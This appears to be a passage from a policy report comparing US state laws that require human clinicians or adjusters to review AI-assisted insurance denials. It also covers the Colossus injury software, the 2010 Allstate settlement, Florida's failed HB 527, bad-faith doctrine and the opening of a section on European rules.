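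A medical director who saw only billing codes would have trouble meeting that standard. The statute covers reviews before, during and after treatment, so it applies to a bill for a vitamin D test as well as a request for surgery. It also covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna's description of PxDx as software but not AI or an algorithm would not exempt it.

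Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The legislature evidently still expected software to reach conclusions about patients, because it required each tool to base "its determination" on the patient's own history and circumstances and not "solely on a group dataset". A tool like nH Predict could therefore compare a patient with thousands of others if it also used the patient's own records. The tool must not "supplant" a health care provider's decision-making, but the legislature did not define "supplant".

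The ban on delay is hard to interpret. If software immediately approves 80 of 100 requests and queues the other 20 for a nurse, the wait for those 20 patients could count as delay. But the statute gives insurers up to five business days for an ordinary decision and 72 hours for an urgent one, so the legislature clearly expected some waiting.

The statute is also unclear about automatic approvals. It reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, and an automatic approval is arguably such a determination. But the same sentence refers back to the older rule, which restricts only denials and modifications, so insurers can plausibly read it as not restricting automatic approvals.

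A California plan that refuses a request must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A physician who signed thousands of refusals a month might therefore receive many calls. But the statute sets no minimum review time and does not require the clinician to read the record before seeing the software's conclusion. A reviewer could therefore glance at the three required items and say that she had considered them.

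### Independent judgement in Arizona and Utah

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request as medically unnecessary. Under the bill, which does not mention AI, the director must form an independent medical judgement during that review, and a recommendation from "any other source" cannot be the only basis for the decision.

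"Any other source" includes a nurse as well as a computer. A medical director who pasted in a nurse's wording and moved on, as Debby Day said happened at Cigna, would probably break this rule. So would a doctor who signed 50 PxDx denials in ten seconds, because the director must review each denial individually.

An earlier version of the Arizona bill would have banned the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds. The legislature dropped the ban, but insurers cannot avoid the final text by arguing that their software is not AI. They can still use software to draft a denial for the director. The phrase "review the denial" suggests that the draft comes first, which could make the director's review less independent.

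Arizona does little to check that the medical director has complied. An older law requires the director who made a denial to sign it, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The signature identifies who was responsible for the denial but doesn't show what that person read before making it.

The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) will introduce almost the same standard on 1 January 2027. The person who denies a prior authorization request must either know about the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. Unlike other reviewers, someone who consults a specialist need not exercise independent medical judgement, but he still may not rely solely on anyone's recommendation. This exception is reasonable for a general practitioner who defers to a cardiologist about a heart valve. But Utah doesn't require the specialist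 to exercise independent judgement either, so perhaps some requests can be denied without anyone having to exercise it.

### States that bar AI as the sole basis for a denial

The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) allows insurers to use AI for an "initial review" of a prior authorization request but not as the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading it. Starting in January 2027, only another physician in the same or a similar specialty may deny a physician's request, and that reviewer must sign a statement of the reasons. From that date, the treating physician may also request a consultation with a qualified reviewer, which must take place within seven business days of the denial notice.

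The insurer must also send the doctor a written attestation of the reviewer's specialty, training and expertise, but it does not have to attest that the reviewer opened the patient's record.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) bars using AI as the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care. Like California law, it also requires a clinician to review and consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A Washington reviewer who ignored this information would therefore break the law even if AI was only one of several reasons for the denial.

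Nebraska's LB 77 bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial and requires them to disclose its use, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) forbids denials based "solely on the output" of an AI system "without human review and approval". The legislators declared at the start of the act that clinicians making these decisions should be able to exercise "professional judgment and ethical reasoning", but the operative section requires only that a competent professional review and approve the denial and that someone review the plan's terms of coverage.

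### Different wording in Georgia, Texas, Alabama and Maryland

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) expressly allows software to "participate in decision-making processes" from January 2027. The software may not issue a denial until a qualified human reviewer has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates", broadly meaning a clinician in a comparable field. It also may not "supersede the judgment" of that peer. Legislators chose this wording over an earlier draft that combined the rule about the peer's judgement with a test of whether software was the sole basis for a decision.

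A clinical peer can take part in a review without having the power to decide the case. *Strengthening Utilization Review for Medical Necessity*, by the consumer group Georgians for a Healthy Future, explains that Georgia insurers can already deny care after a discussion with a clinical peer, and describes a separate bill that would require the peer to agree. SB 444 stops software from overruling the peer, but it does not clearly stop a manager from doing so. If a peer wanted to approve a scan and a manager sided with the software's recommendation to deny it, the insurer could argue that the manager, not the software, had overruled the peer.

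Texas legislators twice revised the limits on software in *S.B. No. 815* (2025). As introduced, the bill would have barred AI only as the "sole basis" of a denial. A committee substitute would have barred software from even suggesting a denial or assisting with one. The final text, as passed, bars the use of an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination".

If software finds that a patient fails one of three criteria and a physician checks only the other two, the software has probably "partly" made the denial. A recommendation alone is a less clear case. Legislators removed "suggest" and "recommend" from the committee's ban but kept both words in the definition of an automated decision system. An insurer could argue that the removal was deliberate and that its software may still recommend denials to a physician. The Kansas researchers read the law more strictly,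 as limiting insurers to administrative support and fraud detection, although the ban does not prevent automatic approvals.

The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires a licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate any recommendation or conclusion of artificial intelligence" in light of the patient's clinical issues. It is the only one of these laws that treats judging the software's output as a separate skill. But it assumes the reviewer will start with that output, so a physician could evaluate a recommendation competently and still miss something she would have noticed by reading the record first.

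Maryland's HB 820, in force since 1 October 2025, is meant to keep decisions about medical necessity with human clinicians, according to Alston & Bird's *New Maryland Law Regulates Use of AI in Health Care Utilization Management* (2025). As introduced, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* provided that software may not "replace the role of a health care provider" in these decisions. This wording resembles California's ban on supplanting the provider's decision-making and is similarly vague.

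Indiana and Illinois have passed laws on downcoding, which means paying a bill as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. Indiana's HB 1271 bars insurers from downcoding solely on the basis of AI unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, 2026). From January 2028, Illinois's SB 3114 will require a person to make or review every downcoding decision (Becker's Payer Issues, *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*, 2026). Indiana's law is more specific about what the reviewer must examine, while Illinois's requires the reviewer to apply the current national coding guidelines.

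| State | Who decides a denial | Independent judgement required | Records and reports | Audit power | Protection for reviewers in the act's review rules | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Licensed physician or competent health professional | Not in those words; must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Written policies filed with the state; reviewer named to the doctor | Yes, including the software | None | 1 January 2025 |
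| Arizona | Medical director | Yes | None added | None added | None | After 30 June 2026 |
| Georgia | Qualified human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | No, but AI may not supersede the peer's judgement | None added | None added | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | Licensed physician or health professional | Not in those words; must consider the patient's history and circumstances | Yearly share of denials aided by AI; reviewer's credentials in the notice | Yes, of AI policies and procedures | None | 11 June 2026 |
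| Iowa | Physician or clinical peer in a similar specialty, from 2027 | No | Signed reasons and attested qualifications, from 2027 | No AI audit power; commissioner can penalize violations | None | 1 July 2026 for the AI rule; 1 January 2027 for reviewers |
| Texas | Act does not specify | No, but software may not make a denial even partly | Denial notice with reasons and criteria | Yes, at any time | None added; an older rule limits denial targets | 1 September 2025, for plans issued or renewed from 2026 |
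| Utah | Person who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Yes, unless the person consults a specialist | AI disclosure; public figures on denials and appeals | None added | None | 1 January 2027 |
| Alabama | Licensed physician or competent health professional | No | Yearly certification | Investigation on reasonable grounds | None | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado | Competent licensed or regulated professional | No | Audit logs; disclosures to regulators | None added | None | 1 January 2027 |

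These laws also cover different stages of review. The laws in California, Arizona and Texas cover denials of payment after treatment, the kind PxDx produces. The AI rules in Washington, Iowa and Alabama cover only prior authorization, as does Utah's independent-judgement rule.

### A denial that passes one test and fails the other

A doctor requests an MRI of a patient's shoulder. The insurer's guideline requires six weeks of physiotherapy first. The insurer's AI system finds no record of physiotherapy and recommends denial. A physician at the insurer checks that the guideline requires six weeks, then signs the denial. She doesn't open the 60-page medical record, in which a letter on page 41 describes two months of physiotherapy.

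AI was not the sole basis for this denial, because it also rested on the guideline and on the physician's check of it. If she was an orthopaedic specialist, the insurer could make a good case that it had complied with Iowa's law. But she did not exercise the independent medical judgement that Arizona requires, because she accepted the software's finding on the only question that mattered, whether this patient had tried physiotherapy, without checking it.

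Under a law that prohibits denials based solely on AI, an insurer needs to show only that something else contributed to the denial, which is nearly always true once a person has opened the file. Whether a reviewer's judgement is independent depends on how she reached her conclusion. A physician who denies a scan she would have approved without the software's recommendation has not exercised independent judgement.

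An insurer could test for this by having reviewers decide a sample of old cases again without the software's recommendations and comparing their decisions with the originals. Neither Arizona nor Utah requires such a test. Without one, the stronger standard is hard to enforce, because a physician can always say she thought about the case and agreed with the software. A regulator who doubted her would want to know which documents she opened, how long she spent on them and how often she disagreed with the software.

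Colorado's law comes closer to requiring that kind of evidence. From 2027, an AI system used for utilization review must produce and retain "documentation, audit logs, and model-governance records", but these need not show what the human reviewer read. Colorado has the most detailed record-keeping requirements of the states but one of the weaker standards for reviewers, since it requires only that a clinician review and approve the denial.

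Lawyers' and researchers' summaries tend not to distinguish the two tests clearly. Silverboard and colleagues write that the 2026 laws share one principle, that an insurer cannot use AI as the sole basis for denying care. This fairly describes the minimum, but an insurer that designed its procedures to meet only that minimum could break Arizona law.

### How much review is enough?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on AI's proposed decisions but gives no clear framework for how much review is enough. He said that over time people tend to become a little lazy and approve whatever a computer suggests.

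His criticism matters because insurers that already have a person sign each denial would not have to change anything under a rule that requires only a sign-off. In a survey by state regulators, described by the Kansas Legislative Research Department, 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, but only 12% to deny them. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a House committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". If he is right, a ban on denials by AI would have little effect on Cigna.

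The criticism applies most clearly to the wording of Colorado's law ("review and approval") and Georgia's ("participates"). It applies less to California and Washington, which list what the clinician must consider, and to Arizona, which requires independent judgement. But even in those states, a clinician could spend only ten seconds considering a patient's history.

A minimum review time would be a crude solution. Some cases are obvious within a minute, and a reviewer could meet the minimum by leaving a file open without reading it. Mello's team proposes that a clinician assess complex requests without an AI-made summary or recommendation. That would be more precise than anything in these statutes, but it would also cost insurers more.

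Insurers argue that the laws are already too burdensome. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that "regulatory burden is real". He said the time insurers spend on a patchwork of state and federal laws leaves them less time to make sure patients get the right care. The trade association AHIP opposed a Rhode Island bill on AI in coverage denials and wants a single national policy. Its spokesperson said that AI can close gaps in care and reduce administrative work.

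The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is strongest for reporting requirements. An insurer operating in several states may have to calculate its share of AI-aided denials for Washington, send quarterly reports to Maryland and publish appeal figures in Utah. Requirements for human review conflict less, and an insurer that had a specialist read every record and decide independently would probably satisfy most of these states.

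Individually reviewing a bill like Nick van Terheyden's could still cost nearly as much as paying it. An insurer might pay such bills without contesting them, which would help patients like him but could raise premiums if many of the tests were unnecessary.

Delay is a weaker objection because most of these laws let software approve requests immediately, so human review mainly slows requests that the insurer might refuse. A patient who waits three days for an approval is usually better off than one who is denied instantly and has to appeal. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, also pointed out that patients face delays even though insurers already use AI.

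### Penalties for reviewers who disagree

None of the nine acts in the table added an explicit rule against punishing a reviewer who overrides the software. A medical director in Arizona who lost her job for approving too much care could argue that her employer stopped her from exercising the judgement that state law requires. That argument might persuade a regulator to take action against the insurer, but Arizona's act doesn't entitle her to her job back.

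Other parts of a state's law may offer more protection. An older Texas rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Texas § 4201.253* (2026), bars companies from basing utilization reviewers' pay, employment, evaluations or performance standards on a volume of denials that is inconsistent with the state's utilization review law. This is broader than the federal Medicaid rule, which covers only pay.

A target of 20 denials a day would be the most obvious violation, though the company might reply that it counted only proper denials. A minimum rate of agreement with software could also act as a denial quota. A reviewer who must agree with the software at least 95% of the time, and who receives 200 files all recommended for denial, has to deny at least 190 of them. A quota for review speed alone would be harder to challenge, as it is under the federal rules.

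### Audits, reports and fines

California regulators can inspect an insurer's software and must discuss compliance in their reports on periodic on-site surveys of health plans. They can impose a penalty for each violation, and a plan that willfully breaks the law commits a crime. Texas's insurance commissioner may audit the use of automated systems "at any time". Washington's commissioner may audit an insurer's policies and procedures for using AI, though these may not reflect what reviewers actually do.

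These powers are useful only if officials look at individual cases. An auditor who read the California statute closely could ask an insurer for 100 denials and check whether each reviewer had opened the medical record. The insurer's written policy would probably require this, but it wouldn't show whether reviewers complied.

Alabama's law is much easier on insurers. An authorized representative can satisfy its requirements, including that a competent professional make every denial, by attesting to compliance. The attestation can be based on "reasonable reliance" on internal policies, procedures and outside vendors. The state can investigate if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, but for a first offence it can only recover the costs of the investigation and order the insurer to correct its procedures.

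Alabama can fine an insurer up to $5,000 for repeat violations that amount to a general business practice. That is far less than Cigna expected to save by adding a single nerve test to PxDx, so it would hardly deter a large insurer. The state can also suspend or revoke the insurer's licence, which is a serious threat if the insurer believes officials would carry it out. Iowa's commissioner can suspend a company's authority to conduct utilization review for a pattern of violations.

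Reports to regulators could identify insurers that deserve an audit. Washington State's legislature requires larger insurers to report each year, starting in October 2026, what percentage of their denials were "aided by artificial intelligence". The legislature did not define "aided", so an insurer whose software summarized every file might report 100%, while another with the same software might report zero because a physician made each decision.

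The public may not see these percentages. Washington's commissioner must publish other prior authorization data without naming the insurers, but the provision on the public report does not expressly include the AI percentage. According to Silverboard and colleagues, Maryland's HB 1563 requires quarterly reports on denials that state whether the insurer used AI, and it lets the commissioner investigate significant increases.

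Like the federal data, these reports would not show override rates. An insurer whose physicians overrode the software in 30% of cases could report that AI aided every denial, and so could an insurer whose physicians never overrode it.

### Self-insured plans and federal preemption

None of these state laws binds self-insured employer plans, so two patients in Phoenix who need the same scan can have different protections even if the same company handles their requests. Arizona law requires a medical director to exercise independent judgement before denying the scan to a patient whose employer buys insurance. A patient in a self-insured plan depends on ERISA, which does not require a clinician to make the initial decision.

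The company might use one procedure for both women because it is simpler, but Arizona cannot require it to. State laws may not help members of Medicare Advantage plans either. An insurer would probably argue that federal Medicare law preempts these statutes. UnitedHealth used a preemption argument successfully against most of the claims in Lokken.

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state regulation of AI in general. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that proposed to sue states with "excessive" AI regulation and restrict some of their federal funding. It exempted some policies, including those that protect children. The order presented state rules as an obstacle to American companies in a race with foreign adversaries.

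An executive order does not usually override a state law by itself. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told KFF Health News that the power to preempt state law generally comes from Congress, which had twice considered barring states from regulating AI and declined. She thought a challenge to the order would very likely succeed. The threat of lost funding could still discourage a state from passing or enforcing a law while courts considered the question.

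Republican-led Alabama, Georgia, Iowa and Utah still passed laws in 2026 after the order, as did Democratic-led Colorado and Washington. Washington's bill passed both houses with no votes against it. Bills died in New Hampshire and Louisiana, while others were still pending in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma in July, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

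If Congress barred states from regulating AI, the effect would depend on how it defined an AI regulation. State bans on using AI as the sole basis for a denial would be the easiest to preempt. Arizona's statute might survive, because it regulates how a medical director reviews a denial and applies in the same way whether or not the insurer uses AI.

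## Home, car and injury claims: Colossus, NAIC guidance and Florida's HB 527

Most state laws on human review apply only to health insurance. Home and car insurers also use software to estimate damage from photographs, flag possible fraud and value injuries. Many of their disputes with customers are about how much to pay, so an adjuster, the employee who investigates and settles a claim, may override the software by paying more than it recommends.

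In 2010 Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, agreed with regulators that it would not reward adjusters for settling claims above or below the figure from a program called Colossus. In 2026 Florida's House passed a bill that would have required adjusters to analyse a claim independently of any AI before denying it, but the bill died in the state Senate.

### How Colossus values an injury

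Suppose a driver suffers whiplash in a crash and claims compensation from the other driver's insurer. The adjuster enters the injured driver's diagnosis, treatment and prognosis into Colossus, a program with about 600 injury profiles. Colossus applies roughly 10,000 rules to score the injury's severity, then converts the score into a dollar range for "general damages", mostly pain and suffering. State regulators described these steps in their agreement with Allstate, attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010).

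The adjuster enters medical bills and lost wages separately, and Colossus adds them to its range for pain and suffering. Suppose that range is $4,800 to $6,000 and the driver has $4,000 in medical bills, making the total $8,800 to $10,000. If the adjuster decides she was 10% to blame for the crash, the total falls to between $7,920 and $9,000.

The result depends heavily on what the adjuster enters. Romano and Hunter (2012), in *Low Ball*, explain that an adjuster who records a complete recovery will get a lower range than one who records continuing symptoms. Romano had been Allstate's leading expert on Colossus, but he had since joined the Consumer Federation of America, the advocacy group that published the report, and he and Hunter were campaigning for tighter regulation. Much of their evidence comes from internal documents made public through Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation,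 a class action against insurers and software companies, including Colossus's seller.

### Adjusters' freedom to pay more

Insurers gave adjusters very different amounts of freedom. An employee of Westfield Insurance took notes, some of them in 1999, on how other companies used Colossus, and the notes later surfaced in the Hensley case. Ohio Casualty used what the industry called the "hammer" approach, which required adjusters to use Colossus for qualifying claims and stay within its range. Only a manager could waive this requirement. Motorists Mutual let adjusters exceed the range with a supervisor's approval, while St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster. These are one competitor's notes of what the companies said, so they may not describe daily practice accurately.

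An undated internal Allstate memo allowed adjusters to pay more than the top of the range if the amount was within their own settlement authority, but added that staff "want to stay within the Colossus range or below in most cases". The memo doesn't explain why. Adjusters may have trusted the software or known what their managers preferred. The reason was more obvious at Ohio Casualty, which tied "Colossus goals" to compensation, according to the Westfield notes.

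Some adjusters apparently found a way around the range. Insurance Services Office (ISO), which sold a rival program, wrote in a paper for potential customers that Colossus initially cut payments by about 20%, but the savings later shrank to between 1% and 7% at most insurers. ISO said adjusters had learned which answers produced the figure they wanted. It advertised its own program as a remedy because the program recorded every valuation an adjuster ran and could alert a supervisor when someone ran eight or ten on the same claim. ISO had a commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, but the behaviour it described is plausible.

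Suppose an adjuster thinks a claim is worth $12,000, but the software's range stops at $10,000. If he changes the prognosis until the range includes $12,000, the file will show a settlement within the range. A regulator who counted only payments outside the range would conclude that the adjuster had agreed with the software.

Adjusters' decisions also affect later claimants, because insurers periodically "tune" Colossus to match recent settlements. Under the procedure attached to Allstate's agreement, the company divides the total it paid by the total Colossus recommended, and generally adjusts the program if the result is below 0.98 or above 1.02. Romano and Hunter explain that the comparison uses the top of the recommended range.

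Suppose the top figure for an injury is $10,000, and adjusters who must stay within the range pay $9,000 on average. The ratio is 0.90, so the insurer lowers the top figure to $9,000, and the new range is $7,200 to $9,000. If adjusters settle in the middle again, they will pay $8,100, and the next tuning will lower the range further. An insurer that prevents overrides also loses the evidence that its figures are too low. NORC's learning model for health insurance has a similar weakness, because nurses cannot correct denials they never see.

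Allstate's procedure also flags any settlement at least 50% above or below the top figure for possible removal. Staff are supposed to remove it only if factors that Colossus does not consider largely explain the payment. If they were careless, they could discard the strongest disagreements with the software.

### The 2010 settlement

Illinois, Florida, Iowa and New York led an 18-month examination of Allstate's injury claims. The examiners interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and analysed data on nearly two million claims, but decided not to review individual files. They found no "institutional issues involving underpayment" and no evidence of a rule requiring adjusters to settle within the Colossus range. But they found that Allstate needed to oversee the software more closely.

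Allstate paid $10 million, mainly to train state examiners in claims software. Insurance Journal (2010) counted 45 participating states, while Romano and Hunter counted 47. Allstate also agreed to follow the tuning procedure, submit to annual compliance reviews and tell claimants that it might use Colossus.

Allstate's most important promise for adjusters was that it would not have a policy requiring them to settle "based solely on the value recommended by the Colossus software program", or give them incentives to settle above or below that value. The promise also covered its evaluation consultants, the experienced staff who set the range within which adjusters negotiate. This comes close to NORC's later demand that reviewers be able to disagree "without undue consequences". The recent health statutes added no protection as explicit.

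The promise had limits because adjusters still had to rely on the evaluation consultant's range, which left them little freedom to pay more. Romano and Hunter also object that the agreement ignored the adjusters' superiors, many of whom could earn bonuses. A manager whose bonus depended on low average payments could refuse an adjuster's request to exceed the range without giving the adjuster any incentive. The agreement expired at the end of 2015.

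### The insurers' defence

Allstate did not admit wrongdoing. In a statement reported in ProgramBusiness' *Allstate agrees to pay 10m to states in claims handling settlement*, it emphasized the examiners' view that claims software can make decisions more objective and efficient. That is a benefit if two people with the same injury would otherwise receive different amounts because they had different adjusters. Steve Nachman, a New York regulator, told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that Colossus had been a "black box" to regulators, but that when they examined it they found irregularities and no systemic underpayment.

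The internal memo from the Hensley case is harder to reconcile with this finding. According to the memo, Allstate tuned Colossus to value claims about 20% below what its regional offices had been paying. Allstate could answer that it had been paying too much, since its injury payments had been rising faster than the industry's. The examiners also found that Allstate settled more than 90% of Colossus claims within the range set by its evaluation consultants, but this doesn't show whether the range was fair.

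Nachman told CLM, a claims-industry organization, that Allstate's regional managers had too much discretion in choosing the settlements used for tuning and that some left out jury verdicts. But according to the agreement, examiners found no evidence of impropriety in any particular selection.

Courts in overtime cases have accepted that adjusters who use software still exercise judgement. Nearly 2,000 adjusters at Farmers, another large insurer, sued for overtime pay, which federal law does not guarantee to administrative employees who exercise discretion and independent judgement. In *Miller v Farmers Insurance* (2006), the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that adjusters still need discretion when they use software to estimate claims, just as they do when they use a reference book. The trial court had found that supervisors granted adjusters' requests for more settlement authority 75% to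 100% of the time.

That approval rate is good evidence that adjusters could get permission to pay more, but it may overstate their freedom, because adjusters might not ask when they expect a refusal. Farmers also audited its files mainly to find cases where it could have paid less, and aimed to limit overpayment to about 2%. However, its adjusters needed a supervisor's approval to deny a claim, but not to pay one within their authority. The "hammer" approach, by contrast, made it harder to pay more than the software recommended.

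### The NAIC's bulletin and the evaluation pilot

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI that state regulators can issue to insurers of all kinds. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) reports that about half the states have adopted it in full or in part. The bulletin sets out how regulators expect insurers to govern their AI so that they comply with existing law, but it has no legal force of its own.

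Those existing laws are enforceable, and some concern human decisions indirectly. For example, the NAIC's model law on claims practices prohibits insurers from refusing to pay claims without a reasonable investigation. An insurer that let software deny a theft claim without anyone looking into the theft might break that rule, even in a state that hasn't adopted the bulletin.

The bulletin does not require a person to make or review a denial. It treats the extent of human involvement in the final decision as one of several factors in how strict an insurer's controls should be. This is sensible if the person can reject the software's conclusion. But an insurer might use a reviewer who merely signs off on denials to make its system look less risky and justify weaker controls.

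The NAIC's surveys give little information about who decides. In its survey of 93 health insurers, the source of the 84% figure for AI use, the NAIC at least asked separately about approving and denying prior authorization requests. The Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) reports that in earlier surveys, 88% of 193 car insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers were using AI or planned to. None of these percentages measures how often employees reject an AI recommendation.

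Regulators are now testing a tool for examining insurers' AI systems. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported that ten insurers would take part and that regulators would not have to use the tool in their examinations. Trade groups complained that companies, unlike regulators, had to participate, and that regulators might penalize insurers for what they found during a test. The groups wanted regulators to use the information only to improve the tool.

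Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, said in 2026 that examiners first ask how a company uses AI and how widely, then may ask for more detail. He did not mention override rates. Examiners could ask for these later, but insurers would be less likely to record them consistently if the standard questions did not include them.

Consumer advocate Eric Ellsworth told regulators that insurers also need a clear procedure for handing control back to a person when a model cannot handle a case. Otherwise, he said, it becomes "nobody's home problem". Such a procedure would help an adjuster who sees that the software has misread a claim, but only if it sends the claim to someone with authority to pay.

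### Florida's HB 527

The final version of the bill, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), covered most types of insurance, including home, car and health, as well as workers' compensation. It allowed AI to recommend denials but required a "qualified human professional" to make them. This person needed legal authority to adjust or deny claims and the ability to use it "over a particular claim", so a supervisor with general authority who could not change the claim under review would not qualify.

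Suppose hail damages a roof and the owner claims $15,000. Software examines photographs, attributes most of the damage to age and recommends paying only $3,000. HB 527 would have required the adjuster to do three things before reducing the payment:

1. Analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI.
2. Review the accuracy of the AI's output.
3. Determine that the policy does not cover the amount refused.

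For the roof, the adjuster's first step might be to read the contractor's report and check what the policy excludes. The second might be to compare the software's conclusion with the photographs and notice that it missed fresh dents. An adjuster who skipped either step would break the law even if the software was right. HB 527 went further than most of the recent health statutes by explicitly requiring both a fresh analysis and a check on the software.

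The bill didn't specify the order of these steps, so an adjuster could read the recommendation to pay $3,000 before looking at the roof. It also set no minimum time for the review.

HB 527 would have required insurers to record who made each decision, the date and time, and the basis for it, including any information from the AI. If the log showed 50 denials in ten seconds, an examiner would have good reason to doubt that anyone had analysed the claims. A slower pace would be harder to interpret, because the bill did not require insurers to record when a review began or which documents the adjuster opened.

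Denial letters would have included contact details and an identifying number for the decision-maker, but not a name. They would also have included a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the denial. An insurer could add that statement to every letter automatically, so the internal records would be much more useful to an examiner than the letters.

These records would not have been enough to calculate an override rate, because the bill required them only when an adjuster denied a claim or reduced a payment. An insurer would not have had to record that an adjuster overrode the software and paid the full $15,000. The bill also did not protect an adjuster from losing her job for overriding the software too often.

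The bill also might not have covered low first offers on injury claims. Colossus would probably have counted as AI, because the bill's definition included any machine-based system that generates recommendations. An earlier version had also covered "algorithms" by name. But an insurer could have argued that a low first offer does not deny a claim or "reduce" a payment, since the insurer has not yet agreed to pay anything. If that argument succeeded, an adjuster could have made the software's offer without following the three steps.

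A House subcommittee approved the bill 18 to 0 in December 2025, and the full House passed it on 5 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). A Florida business lobby opposed it (AIF, *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026*, 2026). The bill died in the Senate Rules Committee on 13 March, and a companion bill died in another committee the same day (Florida Senate, 2026).

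A simpler bill proposed in New Jersey, A5494, would bar insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny home, car and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*). An insurer could argue that an adjuster who signed a denial without reading the file had made the final decision. Florida's bill would have made that argument much harder by requiring independent analysis.

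### Denial without review as bad faith

Courts could require meaningful review even where legislatures have not. Under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim usually has to pay only what it already owed, so it loses little by refusing and hoping the customer gives up. "Bad faith" law lets customers recover additional damages when an insurer refuses unreasonably. In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (2026), Daniel Schwarcz, the law professor who criticized sign-off rules in health insurance, argues that courts should treat an automated denial without meaningful human oversight as a procedural form of bad faith.

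Most courts focus on whether the insurer owed the money. Schwarcz writes that in almost every state a customer cannot win on poor procedure alone and must at least show that the denial was wrong. A common test also excuses an insurer if its duty to pay was "fairly debatable".

Suppose a leaking pipe ruins a kitchen floor, and the owner's policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones. Software classifies the leak as gradual, and an adjuster signs the denial after two seconds. If the leak really was gradual, the owner would lose a bad-faith case in most states, because the insurer owed her nothing. She might win in Washington State, whose Supreme Court held in Coventry Associates v. American States (1998) that a customer can sue over a bad-faith investigation even if the insurer was right about coverage.

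If the leak was plainly sudden, existing law helps the owner more. Some states already let courts treat poor procedure as evidence that an insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for a denial, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Schwarcz cites an Iowa case, Bellville v. Farm Bureau (2005), as an example. The two-second review would strengthen her case, but she could probably win without a new doctrine.

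Schwarcz's proposal could matter most when experts disagree about the leak. If a jury decided it was sudden, the insurer would owe the money, but its lawyers could argue that the issue was fairly debatable and so the insurer had not acted in bad faith, even though nobody at the company had considered the issue before the denial. Schwarcz suggests that some states could treat automated denial without meaningful review as initial evidence of recklessness, which the insurer would then have to answer, and that others could let customers sue over the procedure alone.

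He bases his case for the second option on research into how people judge fair treatment, which finds that they care about being heard and respected as well as about the result. He argues that an insurer that denies a claim without anyone considering it harms the customer even if the denial is correct. This is a plausible reason to require human review but a weaker basis for damages, because it would be hard to put a dollar value on losing the chance to be heard when the insurer owed the customer nothing. An order to review the claim properly might fit the harm better.

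Schwarcz concedes that human review costs money and that people may reduce accuracy by rejecting correct recommendations. He also accepts that cases about an insurer's whole procedure would be easier to bring as class actions, which could raise premiums. He replies that insurers could automate approvals and save human review for denials. Lemonade, an insurer that relies heavily on software, reported that about 55% of its claims approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025.

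Courts would find it harder to decide whether a review was meaningful. Schwarcz concedes that override rates are ambiguous evidence, and that generative AI can write the documents meant to prove a person considered the claim. But he thinks courts could at least identify extreme cases, where reviewers lack "the time, information, authority, or incentive to disagree". Evidence about targets and discipline would then be directly relevant, as it has become in the naviHealth lawsuit. If an insurer punished adjusters for paying too much, the punishment would be evidence against the insurer, but the adjusters would gain no legal protection.

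The doctrine would also fail to help many people who might need it. ERISA blocks state bad-faith claims over employer health plans, which cover more than 150 million people, and generally limits members to recovering the benefits they were owed. Bad-faith law can apply to home and car insurance, but Schwarcz acknowledges that the evidence that insurers hand denials over to software is more limited there than in health insurance.

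## European and UK rules on human intervention in automated decisions

European law regulates automated denials mainly through data protection. Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted significant decisions that software makes about people without meaningful human involvement, including decisions in every line of insurance. A person who receives such a decision can usually require someone with authority to reconsider it. The EU's AI Act adds oversight duties for high-risk systems, but those duties do not apply yet and will not cover most insurance claims. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026.

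### An automatically refused claim under Article 22

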